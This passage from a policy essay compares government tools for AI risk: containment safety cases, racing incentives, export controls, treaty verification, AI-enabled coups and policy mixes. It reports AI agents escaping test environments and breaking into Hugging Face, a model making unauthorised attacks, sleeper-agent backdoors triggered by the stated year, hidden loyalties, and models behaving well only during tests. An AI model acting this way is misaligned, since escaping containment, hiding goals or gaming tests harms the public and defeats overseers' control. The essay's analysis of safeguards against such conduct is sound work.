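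A limit on development would give researchers more time to develop better tests, but it would need to come with research funding and a condition for lifting it. One possible condition is that outside testers can reliably identify models that researchers have secretly trained to hide bad aims. A limit in one country could also let others move ahead, which is why some companies propose to slow down together.

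Safety cases focused on containment are the best of these options to require now, because officials can check much of the evidence without first solving the measurement problem. Research funding is worthwhile in any case. The argument for limiting the pace becomes much stronger if agents keep escaping from environments that competent reviewers have approved.

### Would ordinary rules be enough?

Sceptics see the 2026 incidents as failures of ordinary computer security. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* points out that such tests usually set up a path for an attack, and that models do not necessarily go rogue on their own. It recommends restricting internet access first. Both incidents happened in tests with reduced safeguards and impossible tasks. Sceptics think existing rules on negligence, product safety and computer security already give companies enough reason to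 fix such problems.

The sceptics are right that better isolation and monitoring should come first, since they would probably have prevented most of the harm in July. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) draws a similar lesson, that test environments must prevent harm no matter how a model behaves.

But ordinary rules were already in force in July, and they did not make OpenAI apply its own safeguards to internal tests. Product safety law also mostly concerns products that fail to work properly. Chin distinguishes such failures from cases in which an AI system succeeds at something nobody wants, and the agents that skillfully broke into Hugging Face fit the second description. Ordinary rules could be enough if developers can contain each new generation of models with known security methods. If they cannot, a government that relied on those rules would learn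 that they had failed only after another break-in, when the agents may be harder to stop.

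## Which tools fit racing and seizures of power?

In racing and seizures of power, the government may itself be a source of the danger, so laws that bind companies are not enough.

### A race that nobody wants

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each decide whether to be cautious or race. The table shows what each outcome is worth to them on an invented scale, with A's value first.

| | B is cautious | B races |
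|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies do best if both are cautious, but a company that is cautious alone loses customers to its rival and still faces the danger from the rival's model. If A thinks B will be cautious with probability p, caution is worth 4p to A on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Caution is worth more only if p is above two thirds, so A may race even if it thinks B will probably be cautious.

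A government can change this by fining companies that race. If the expected fine lowers the payoff from racing by k points, A prefers caution whenever p, the chance that B will be cautious, is above (2 − k)/3. When k is 1, that threshold is one in three. When k is above 2, A prefers caution whatever B does.

Companies may value winning more than the table assumes. If racing against a cautious rival were worth 5 points instead of 3, each company would race even if it were certain the other would be careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust between the companies would not stop them from racing, but an expected fine of more than 2 points still could.

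A domestic law works only on the companies it binds. If the two competitors are the United States and China, no court can fine either of them, so each has to rely on seeing what the other does and responding in time. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

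### Slowing down voluntarily

Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down a little. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on capabilities to areas such as alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones.

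The delay probably buys very little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Waiting periods do more, especially the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require. The group's median estimates assume that developers observe the wait throughout the period of rapid progress:

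| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The two analyses are not independent, and nobody has tested the group's model against a real period of automated research. Even so, neither analysis suggests that Amodei's proposed wait would provide the extra year or two that he argued in September could greatly reduce the risk.

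Critics disagree about what should replace it. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while it seeks a deal with China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all and points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei first proposed slowing it.

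According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued in June that if one laboratory paused, others would take the lead. The company thought a credible slowdown would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check the others.

### A shared limit needs a shared measure

On the same day that Amodei announced the delay, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to AI capability and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment. It argues that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind. But the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI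 wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the correct next piece of text at each of N positions, then

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems. Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

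Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but sees problems with basing a limit on them. Perplexity doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. According to the Rupture Brief, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on perplexity would therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

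Each company also measures perplexity on its own private code, so scores are not comparable across companies. A government tester could solve this by testing every model on the same secret set of text. This would not solve the reinforcement learning problem, so a limit would also need tests of finished models or of the computing power used at every stage. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Outside evaluators would need access to company records to check any of these.

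Companies that agree with each other to hold back products may also break competition law. Congress could exempt safety agreements, but a mandate would avoid the problem and also bind companies that refused to join.

### Slowing a rival with export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Few companies design and make such chips, which gives the controls good targets, but the chips are small and valuable enough to smuggle. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced they had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips.

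Chinese companies could also get around the controls by renting computers with these chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). To enforce it, officials have to find out who is really renting a computer through a chain of resellers.

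The rule could slow Chinese AI developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources saying that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all such access. Moonshot may have reason to exaggerate the damage. But in 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of its Chinese competitor DeepSeek, had already called the chip restrictions his company's main problem, ahead of money.

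The controls have not stopped Chinese developers, whose best models are only a few months behind. But China might have caught up or taken the lead without the controls, so the small gap does not show that the controls failed. Nobody can measure how much they slowed China, because there is no similar country without restrictions to compare it with.

A longer American lead reduces danger only if the United States uses the extra time to be careful. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years, so on his view no realistic lead is long enough without an agreement. Export controls could also make an agreement harder to reach by convincing China that the United States wants to win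 rather than slow down. Amodei supports both tighter controls and talks. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he backs three chip-control measures that Congress could attach to its annual defence bill.

In October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that one stated aim is to prevent misuse. The draft restricts deploying some models overseas but not access to them through websites or apps, and it exempts technology that is already public. These rules might keep some dangerous technology from spreading, but they would do almost nothing to slow the race because they do not limit what Chinese companies develop at home.

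### What treaties have achieved

Export controls can slow a rival without its consent, but slowing both sides requires an agreement. Governments have negotiated such agreements for other dangerous technologies, and the results have varied widely.

| Treaty | How others can check compliance | Result | Serious failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (in force 1970) | Inspectors measure nuclear material and visit facilities | Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s | North Korea left and built a bomb |
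| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | No inspections | Most members appear to comply, but nobody can be sure | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Inspectors visit weapons sites and chemical plants | Members destroyed all 72,000 tonnes of the weapons they had declared | Syria used sarin after joining |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1989) | National reports and measurements of the air | Production of ozone-destroying chemicals fell by about 99 percent | Factories in China secretly made a banned gas |

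Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) audit nuclear material by comparing how much a state should have with how much they measure. They look for missing amounts large enough to make a bomb, such as eight kilograms of plutonium. If a state could quickly turn the missing material into a weapon, they aim to notice the loss within about a month, so that other governments have time to react.

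This system missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, which came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors had regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site, but they checked only the material and buildings that Iraq had declared. States then negotiated an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and lets them take environmental samples. In 1992 the agency caught North Korea understating its plutonium production, but it could not force the country to stop. The treaty is only part of the reason so few states have nuclear weapons, since the United States also promised to defend many of its allies and pressed others to give up their programmes.

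The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then employed tens of thousands of people to work on biological weapons, including at the Sverdlovsk laboratory. States tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the plan in 2001. It argued that inspectors would probably miss cheating and would expose the secrets of its drug companies and biological defence programmes. Chemical weapons are easier to inspect for because armies need them by the tonne. But that explains only part of the difference between the biological treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Most armies no longer wanted chemical weapons by the 1990s, so they also had less to give up by joining.

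The Montreal Protocol gave countries reasons to join. Members could not trade the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, so those countries lost more potential trading partners as membership grew. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that this made joining attractive. Rich countries also set up a fund that has paid poorer ones more than $4 billion to switch to substitutes. China and India joined after governments agreed to create the fund, and every country eventually joined. It also helped that chemical companies could already make substitutes and that the treaty required small cuts at first.

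Air measurements also revealed cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government then raided illegal factories, and emissions fell again.

### What an AI treaty would have to check

AI has no equivalent of measuring the air, because a training run leaves no distinctive trace outside the building. Large clusters are still hard to hide, because 100,000 advanced chips use roughly as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. Satellites and power records can reveal where these clusters are, but determining what the chips are doing is much harder. Inspectors would need a register of chips and some way to confirm that a cluster is not training a forbidden model when its operator says it is serving customers. Methods for doing this without exposing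 trade secrets are still immature.

Imperfect checks can still help. In the payoff table, a cautious side gets nothing if its rival races. If checks let it notice the racing early enough to resume its own work, it might get 1.5 points instead. It would then prefer caution if it thought its rival had more than a one-in-three chance of being cautious, down from two in three. Speed matters especially for AI, where a six-month investigation would be useless if a cheater could gain a decisive lead in three months.

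Export controls could become part of such a treaty. Only countries that accepted inspections could buy chips, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that did not join. China would gain something it wants in return for a limit, and the United States would gain information it cannot get by investigating smuggling. The deal would appeal less to China as its own chips improve, which is a reason to try it soon.

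No such treaty is close. So far, the United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A Chatham House analysis recommends drafting agreements before a crisis. Governments did this with a 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, whose text was ready years before they could agree to adopt it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic rules may be good. These would use up some of the American lead, but they would let the United States test inspection methods at home and show that it is willing to slow down.

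### How AI could make a seizure of power easier

Someone who wants to seize a country needs officers to move troops, officials to carry out orders, and engineers to keep communications running, and many of these people can refuse. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed within days. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many soldiers moved slowly or avoided force. Legislators got into their building and voted to lift the decree within about three hours.

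AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the people who might refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways in which it could happen:

- Leaders replace staff and soldiers with AI systems that obey them personally.
- Somebody secretly trains widely used systems to be loyal to them.
- A small group keeps the most capable systems to itself and uses them for planning, hacking and persuasion.

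The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that one of them will expose it. If each participant independently has a 5 percent chance of doing so, a plot that needs 100 people has a 0.6 percent chance of staying secret, while one that needs 10 people and many AI agents has a 60 percent chance.

Officials could begin a seizure of power with lawful steps. To save money, a president might give AI agents the work of prosecutors, tax investigators and intelligence analysts, and have a few loyal aides write the agents' instructions. The agents could then find pretexts to investigate opponents, with no human prosecutor involved who might resign in protest. Armed drones could later make the government less dependent on soldiers.

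A company could also try to seize power by selling an army or civil service a model with a hidden loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. This trigger was simple, and keeping a model loyal to someone across many unfamiliar situations would be much harder. Nobody has yet used AI to seize a country, so the risk can only be inferred from older coups and experiments like this one.

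### When safety policy concentrates power

Some tools meant to reduce other AI risks would make it easier to seize power. One is a state-run laboratory, especially if the law also bans private competitors, because then no one outside the government would have a comparable system to detect or resist abuse.

Secret licensing carries a similar risk. An official who can block a model without explanation can ask for favours in return for approval, such as a version without safeguards for the police or easier access to users' conversations. The company may agree, and the public may never find out. Published standards, written reasons and a right of appeal make it riskier to ask for such favours. Reviewers can keep the details of a weapons test secret and still publish the decision, the legal grounds and the name of the official responsible.

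Governments can also use their purchasing power in this way. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The dispute shows that a company can resist a government demand, at least if it can afford to lose the business. But a country should not have to depend on its suppliers to decide what its army may do.

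### Tools that bind the government

Most of the tools in earlier sections change what companies do. Against officials, a country needs rules that other officials can enforce.

Legislatures can investigate agencies, withhold their funding and limit their powers by law. In 1975 and 1976, a US Senate committee under Frank Church revealed that the FBI and other agencies had spied on and harassed civil rights leaders and other Americans for years. Congress then created permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, a special court to approve surveillance for national security. But Congress had long ignored the abuses, and a legislature led by the president's allies may do so again.

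Courts can stop an illegal programme if somebody brings a case, but secrecy makes them much weaker. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears mostly from the government, and it refused only 11 of almost 34,000 applications from 1979 to 2012. It had the government change or withdraw some applications, so these figures overstate how easily it agreed. But in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the four applications the court had approved to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser.

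Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from the inside, could examine the instructions and records of government AI systems. But their independence is fragile in the United States. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, and a federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. Congress could let an inspector general for AI stay in office until a court approved their removal.

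Limits on military and police use address the most dangerous step directly. American law already restricts the use of federal troops as police, though the Insurrection Act gives the president a broad exception. Curl and Rozenshtein note that Massachusetts restricts police use of facial recognition and that some cities ban its use by government agencies. For more capable systems, a law could require:

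- a named person to authorise any use of force
- several officials from different bodies to approve changes to a military system's instructions
- AI systems to refuse clearly illegal orders and report them to an inspector outside the chain of command
- records that the agency using a system cannot alter

These rules would restore some of the friction that human staff now provide. They have to be in place before agencies depend on AI, because a leader who already controls the systems can ignore the rules. Buying AI from several developers would also help, since a hidden loyalty in one company's systems would then affect only part of the government.

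Disclosure supports all of these tools. If the government has to publish which agencies use AI for surveillance or force, and under what general instructions, journalists and opposition parties can notice when either changes. Emergency powers need transparency too. Chatham House recommends that they apply only when conditions defined in advance are met, with scrutiny, judicial limits and strict transparency.

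Some scholars hope that AI systems could become part of the checks and balances. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some of them as a fourth force in society, alongside people, the state and companies. This works only if the systems do not simply obey their owners. It would be safer to give legislatures, courts and auditors capable systems of their own, so that the executive is not the only branch able to search millions of records for wrongdoing.

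### If government is too weak

A good objection to limiting the state is that it could leave a few executives, whom nobody can vote out, with more power than any elected official. The East India Company is an extreme case. By the early 1800s it had an army of about 200,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's, and ruled much of India for profit. Parliament gradually brought the company under control, but Indians were still ruled from London without a vote on it.

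Open-weight models would spread power more widely, including to malicious users. Encouraging many rival developers has a different drawback, because it can speed up the race.

A government needs the power to stop a dangerous company, but officials do not need control of the company's AI to do that. A regulator can have the right to inspect a laboratory and halt its work without being able to direct its models. An official who abuses the power to halt work can do great economic harm, but cannot use that power to command large numbers of obedient AI agents. The regulator can also report to different people than the agencies that use AI do, and courts can review its orders quickly. This division slows the response to an emergency somewhat, and it depends on legislators setting it up before they need it.

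## How should tools be combined when nobody knows which risk is largest?

The best tools against misuse often do little against loss of control, so a government would like to know which danger is larger, but experts cannot tell it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts from around the world, who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, they put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, above 10 percent for 18 of the risks. With practical countermeasures, five stayed above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

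These figures are hard to take literally, because if 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be 85 percent. The combined chance should be lower because the risks overlap. For example, an AI-assisted attack on a power grid could count under both dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks. But the ratings do not show one danger large enough to justify ignoring the rest, so a government needs to use several tools together, which is called a policy mix.

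### Tools that help or hinder each other

An old rule of thumb from the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen is that a government needs about one tool for each goal, because a single tool is hard to set at the right level for two goals at once. For example, a limit on computing power strict enough to slow an AI race might also leave safety researchers with too little. Howlett (2017) notes in *The Criteria for Effective Policy Design* that Tinbergen also expected governments to add tools to control the side effects of others. But each added tool takes staff and money to run, and some tools work against each other.

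In *Smart Regulation* (1998), a book on environmental policy, Neil Gunningham, Peter Grabosky and Darren Sinclair examined which combinations reinforce each other, which conflict, and which depend on the order or the setting. The same approach works for AI:

| Combination | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and a regulator that can order a pause | Reinforce each other | Reports show the regulator when to act |
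| Whistleblower protection and outside audits | Reinforce each other | Employees can tell auditors where to look |
| Research grants and safety standards | Reinforce each other if the research comes first | The standard can require a method that works |
| Heavy liability and incident reports | Conflict | A candid report gives plaintiffs evidence |
| A compute tax and a strict cap on the same computing | Duplicate each other | Once companies reach the cap, the tax mostly just raises money |
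| A federal compute tax and state tax breaks for data centres | Conflict | One makes computing dearer and the other makes it cheaper |

Liability can strongly discourage reporting. Suppose an AI agent does $50 million of damage to another company, and nobody outside its developer knows whose agent it was. The developer has a 10 percent chance of having to pay for the damage if it keeps quiet and a 40 percent chance if it reports the incident. Reporting therefore raises its expected payment by $15 million, so a $1 million fine for not reporting, the maximum in California's law, would be too small to make reporting worthwhile.

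A much larger fine would help. Congress could also keep incident reports out of lawsuits, as it does with official findings on the causes of air crashes. Victims could still sue using evidence they gathered themselves, so developers would still have a reason to be careful.

Voluntary promises are harder to combine with other tools. Howlett cites Grabosky's warning that strict commands and appeals for voluntary compliance can undermine each other. But in *Beyond Good and Evil in Policy Implementation*, Howlett also reports that self-regulation can work well within a framework of legal rules. Both can be true if the promises go beyond what the law requires. For instance, a law could require developers to monitor their agents, while a voluntary accord covered sharing safety research. If an accord covers the same duty as the law, companies may treat the law as negotiable.

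Some overlap between safeguards is worthwhile. If two safeguards each stop 80 percent of dangerous models and fail for unrelated reasons, together they stop 96 percent. But if a licence and an insurance policy both depend on the same safety test, a dangerous model that wrongly passes the test gets past both.

### What has to come first

In the 1970s and 1980s, the Canadian political scientist Bruce Doern and his colleagues argued that governments should start with the gentlest tool and move to more coercive ones only as needed. *Smart Regulation* gives similar advice. Gentle tools are cheap and provoke little opposition, and if companies break their voluntary promises, legislators have evidence for a stricter law.

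This approach works only if society can survive the failures along the way. It suits AI-assisted fraud, which does limited damage each time, but a permanent loss of control would leave no chance to try a stricter tool. The approach is also slow. A government that tried promises, disclosure and liability for two years each would reach licensing only after six years.

A government can save time by passing the stricter rule in advance, with a trigger that brings it into force. *Radical Optionality* recommends such "if-then commitments". For example, a law could require a licence for internal use of new models once AI agents have broken out of test environments twice in a year. Outsiders must be able to observe the trigger. A score on a safety test would be a poor trigger, because developers could avoid setting it off by testing less, and models might behave well only during the test.

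Some steps depend on others. An agency needs skilled staff before it can use a power to reject models, and auditors need standards before they can audit. Illinois has required audits even though such standards don't exist yet.

But governments rarely get to plan the whole order. Howlett describes how most policy mixes grow by layering, as legislators add new tools to old ones. American AI policy already looks like this. From January 2027, a developer may have to report the same serious incident to three states on different deadlines, and meet separate duties in Europe. A single federal report would be simpler, but separate reports give some protection if one agency ignores a warning.

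### An illustrative choice

The following example uses invented numbers. Licensing cuts the risk from misuse by 20 percent and the risk from loss of control by 40 percent. Spending on defences, such as secure software and vaccines, cuts the risk from misuse by 50 percent and the risk from loss of control by 10 percent. The two policies cost the same, and the government can afford only one.

| Units of risk | Licensing removes | Defence spending removes |
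|---|---|---|
| Misuse 30, loss of control 50 | 6 + 20 = 26 | 15 + 5 = 20 |
| Misuse 60, loss of control 20 | 12 + 8 = 20 | 30 + 2 = 32 |

If M is the risk from misuse and L is the risk from loss of control, licensing removes 0.2M + 0.4L and defence spending removes 0.5M + 0.1L. The difference is 0.3(L − M), so licensing removes more risk exactly when loss of control is the larger risk. This threshold depends on the percentages. If licensing cut loss of control by only 25 percent rather than 40, it would remove more risk than defence spending only when loss of control was more than twice as large a risk as misuse.

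Suppose the government does not know which row of the table is true. Wrongly choosing licensing gives up 12 units of protection, compared with 6 for wrongly choosing defence spending. The government should therefore choose licensing only if it thinks the first row has more than a two-thirds chance of being true. If both rows are equally likely, defence spending removes 26 units on average and licensing removes 23.

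If the government could find out which row was true before choosing, it would remove 29 units of risk on average, 3 more than it could without knowing. Finding out removes no risk directly, but this gain is a reason to fund incident reports and research before anyone knows which rule they will support.

In practice a government can often adopt both licensing and defences, because companies pay most of the cost of licensing while taxpayers pay for defences. If the two policies work independently, together they remove 41 units in the first case and about 45 in the second. Both still draw on the same limited supply of legislators' time and of people who understand AI.

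### Measures that help whichever risk is larger

A measure is best under every weighting if it reduces each risk at least as much as any alternative at the same cost. Hardly any real measure meets that standard, but several help against more than one pathway:

| Measure | Misuse | Loss of control | Racing | Seizure of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Attackers cannot steal a model and strip its safeguards | A model has more trouble copying itself elsewhere | A leader can slow down with less fear of theft | Plotters cannot easily take a private copy |
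| Fixing software flaws | Criminals find fewer ways in | Escaped agents find fewer ways in | Little effect | Courts and opposition parties are harder to hack |
| Skilled public testers | They can find dangerous abilities | They can find dangerous behaviour | They can check a shared limit | They can look for hidden loyalties, if the executive does not control them |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can report missing safeguards | Staff can report near misses | Staff can report broken promises | Staff can report a plot, if the law also protects public employees |

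All four measures leave developers free to build more capable models. This makes them easier to agree on than a cap or a licence, but they may not be enough if the models themselves are the main danger.

### Resilience or restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would put most of the effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can remain in control of it. They oppose policies that restrict powerful models to a few companies, because such limits become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and because relying on a few companies means that one failure can affect everybody.

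They would rather place defences where attacks arrive, for example by using AI to find flaws in software before criminals do. They also propose incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They expect much of this to be useful even if they are wrong about how AI will develop.

Events in 2026 support part of their case. Open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months, so restrictions on access do not work for long. Britain's cyber security agency also found that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen.

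But resilience depends on defenders keeping up and on society getting a chance to recover. Organisations typically take months to fix flaws that attackers are already using, while AI models can now take over even a hardened test network cheaply. Restrictions may be the only way to give defenders those months. Resilience is a sound answer to misuse but only a partial answer to loss of control, because recovery may be impossible if the loss is permanent. In the first row of the illustrative example, defence spending leaves 45 of the 50 units of loss-of-control risk in place.

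### Building capacity before choosing rules

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, who wrote *Radical Optionality*, would prepare the government to regulate well before deciding how strictly to do it. They start from four assumptions:

- AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, within ten years.
- Nobody knows what the main risks and benefits will be.
- A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
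- Building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

They therefore want governments to gather information, test models, protect companies' secrets from spies and hire more experts than current laws require. One idea is a reserve corps of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. These measures would place little burden on companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that under a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have sent the government an email every few months.

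They also want agencies to be able to update definitions. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have lowered the threshold much faster than the legislature.

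Winter and Bullock go too far in saying that governments should spend almost without limit on such preparation. They argue that, with stakes this high, even a 5 percent chance of some benefit would justify the money. The same reasoning would justify nearly any safety measure, even opposite ones such as creating a state laboratory and banning state laboratories. Governments also run short of experts long before they run out of money.

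A more serious problem is that a well-informed government may still fail to act in time. Winter and Bullock oppose a broad ban on state AI laws partly because Congress would struggle to reverse it, noting that only 27 bills became law in 2023. Congress might be just as slow to pass a safety law once the danger was clear. Britain's AISI knew of GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks before the model's release but could not require a fix.

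Powers that take effect automatically after a trigger would reduce this problem, but they resemble the emergency powers that Winter and Bullock leave out because they fear abuse. As a narrow compromise, a regulator could halt a specific training run or release for 30 days, and a court would have to approve any extension.

Resilience and early capacity-building are compatible. Their supporters disagree about how fast AI will change society but want many of the same things. Both approaches leave a gap in protection if a dangerous model appears before the defences are in place or the staff are hired.

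### What governments have done so far

AGORA, a collection of AI laws, standards and similar documents run by Georgetown University's CSET, gives a rough picture of the current mix of policy tools. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examined 147 AI measures that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, most of them parts of annual defence bills. In Hood's terms, Congress mostly gathered information and spent money. The most common approaches were studies, evaluations, government support, meetings of interested groups and the drafting of further guidance. Very few measures set performance requirements for AI systems.

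The count gives a small scholarship programme the same weight as a major safety rule. AGORA also leaves out general laws, such as those on liability for injuries, as Arnold, Schiff and colleagues explain in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*. The archive therefore misses some of the laws that states are now using to sue OpenAI.

*The MIT AI Governance Map* used a language model to classify more than 1,000 AGORA documents by the risks they cover. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the documents most often cover the security of AI systems, governance failure, unreliable performance, privacy and transparency. Power centralisation and risks from interacting AI agents are among the least covered. Yet power centralisation was one of the five risks that experts still rated above 10 percent after countermeasures, and interacting agents carried out the attack on Hugging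 Face.

Most of these documents are American, and many are only proposals. The language model also tends to overstate coverage when a document uses governance terms. Neglected topics may therefore get even less attention than the map shows.

In a 2026 matrix, an analyst scored 21 prominent instruments, including the EU's AI Act and companies' own safety policies, against 29 risks. Scores ranged from 0 for no mention to 3 for specific provisions with enforcement, and the average was 0.64. When the analyst grouped the risks into eight categories, only 2 percent of the scores reached the top level. Anthropic's voluntary policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the AI Act.

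The low average does not show that the laws are poor. If 29 perfect laws each dealt with a different risk, they would average only about 0.1, because each would score zero on the other 28. The lack of enforcement is stronger evidence of a problem, though it is based on one person's reading of what the documents promise and does not measure whether they work. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* notes that there is no standard measure of whether an AI law reduces harm. Most databases just count laws and strategies.

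### Who gains from the choice of tool

Officials may not choose the best tool even when they know which one it is. Salamon calls tool choices "profoundly political" because they give some people more influence than others over how a policy works. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would give private verification firms new business and influence over frontier AI, while the SAFE AI Act draft would give more of that influence to government evaluators. People who agree about the danger will therefore still fight over how the policy is designed.

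National habits also affect which tools governments choose. Salamon contrasts the strong preference for markets in the United States with Britain's greater trust in the state. This difference may help explain why American bills rely on private verifiers while Britain built a public testing institute.

Advocates also propose their favourite tools for one problem after another. A tool may suit the new problem, but people who already support it have a reason not to check. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described how supporters of public transport presented it first as a cure for traffic jams, then for pollution, and later for energy shortages. Similarly, the United States introduced its chip controls in 2022 mainly to hold back China's military, and some supporters now also value them as a way to gain time for AI safety.

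Matching is still useful in such a contest, because it shows what a popular tool cannot do. A legislator who wants to fund defences can do so without pretending that they will control a dangerous model. But a good match also needs a government able to carry it out. Howlett's model of how governments tend to act links their choices to their resources and to the number of targets:

| | Few targets | Many targets |
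|---|---|---|
| Government short of resources or legitimacy | Regulation | Persuasion |
| Government with ample resources and legitimacy | Public provision | Subsidies |

There are only a few frontier developers, so a weak government can try to regulate them, while a stronger one can test their models itself. A government that cannot afford to subsidise security for its many hospitals may do no more than send them warnings. This model of government choices describes what governments tend to do, but does not show that these choices work.

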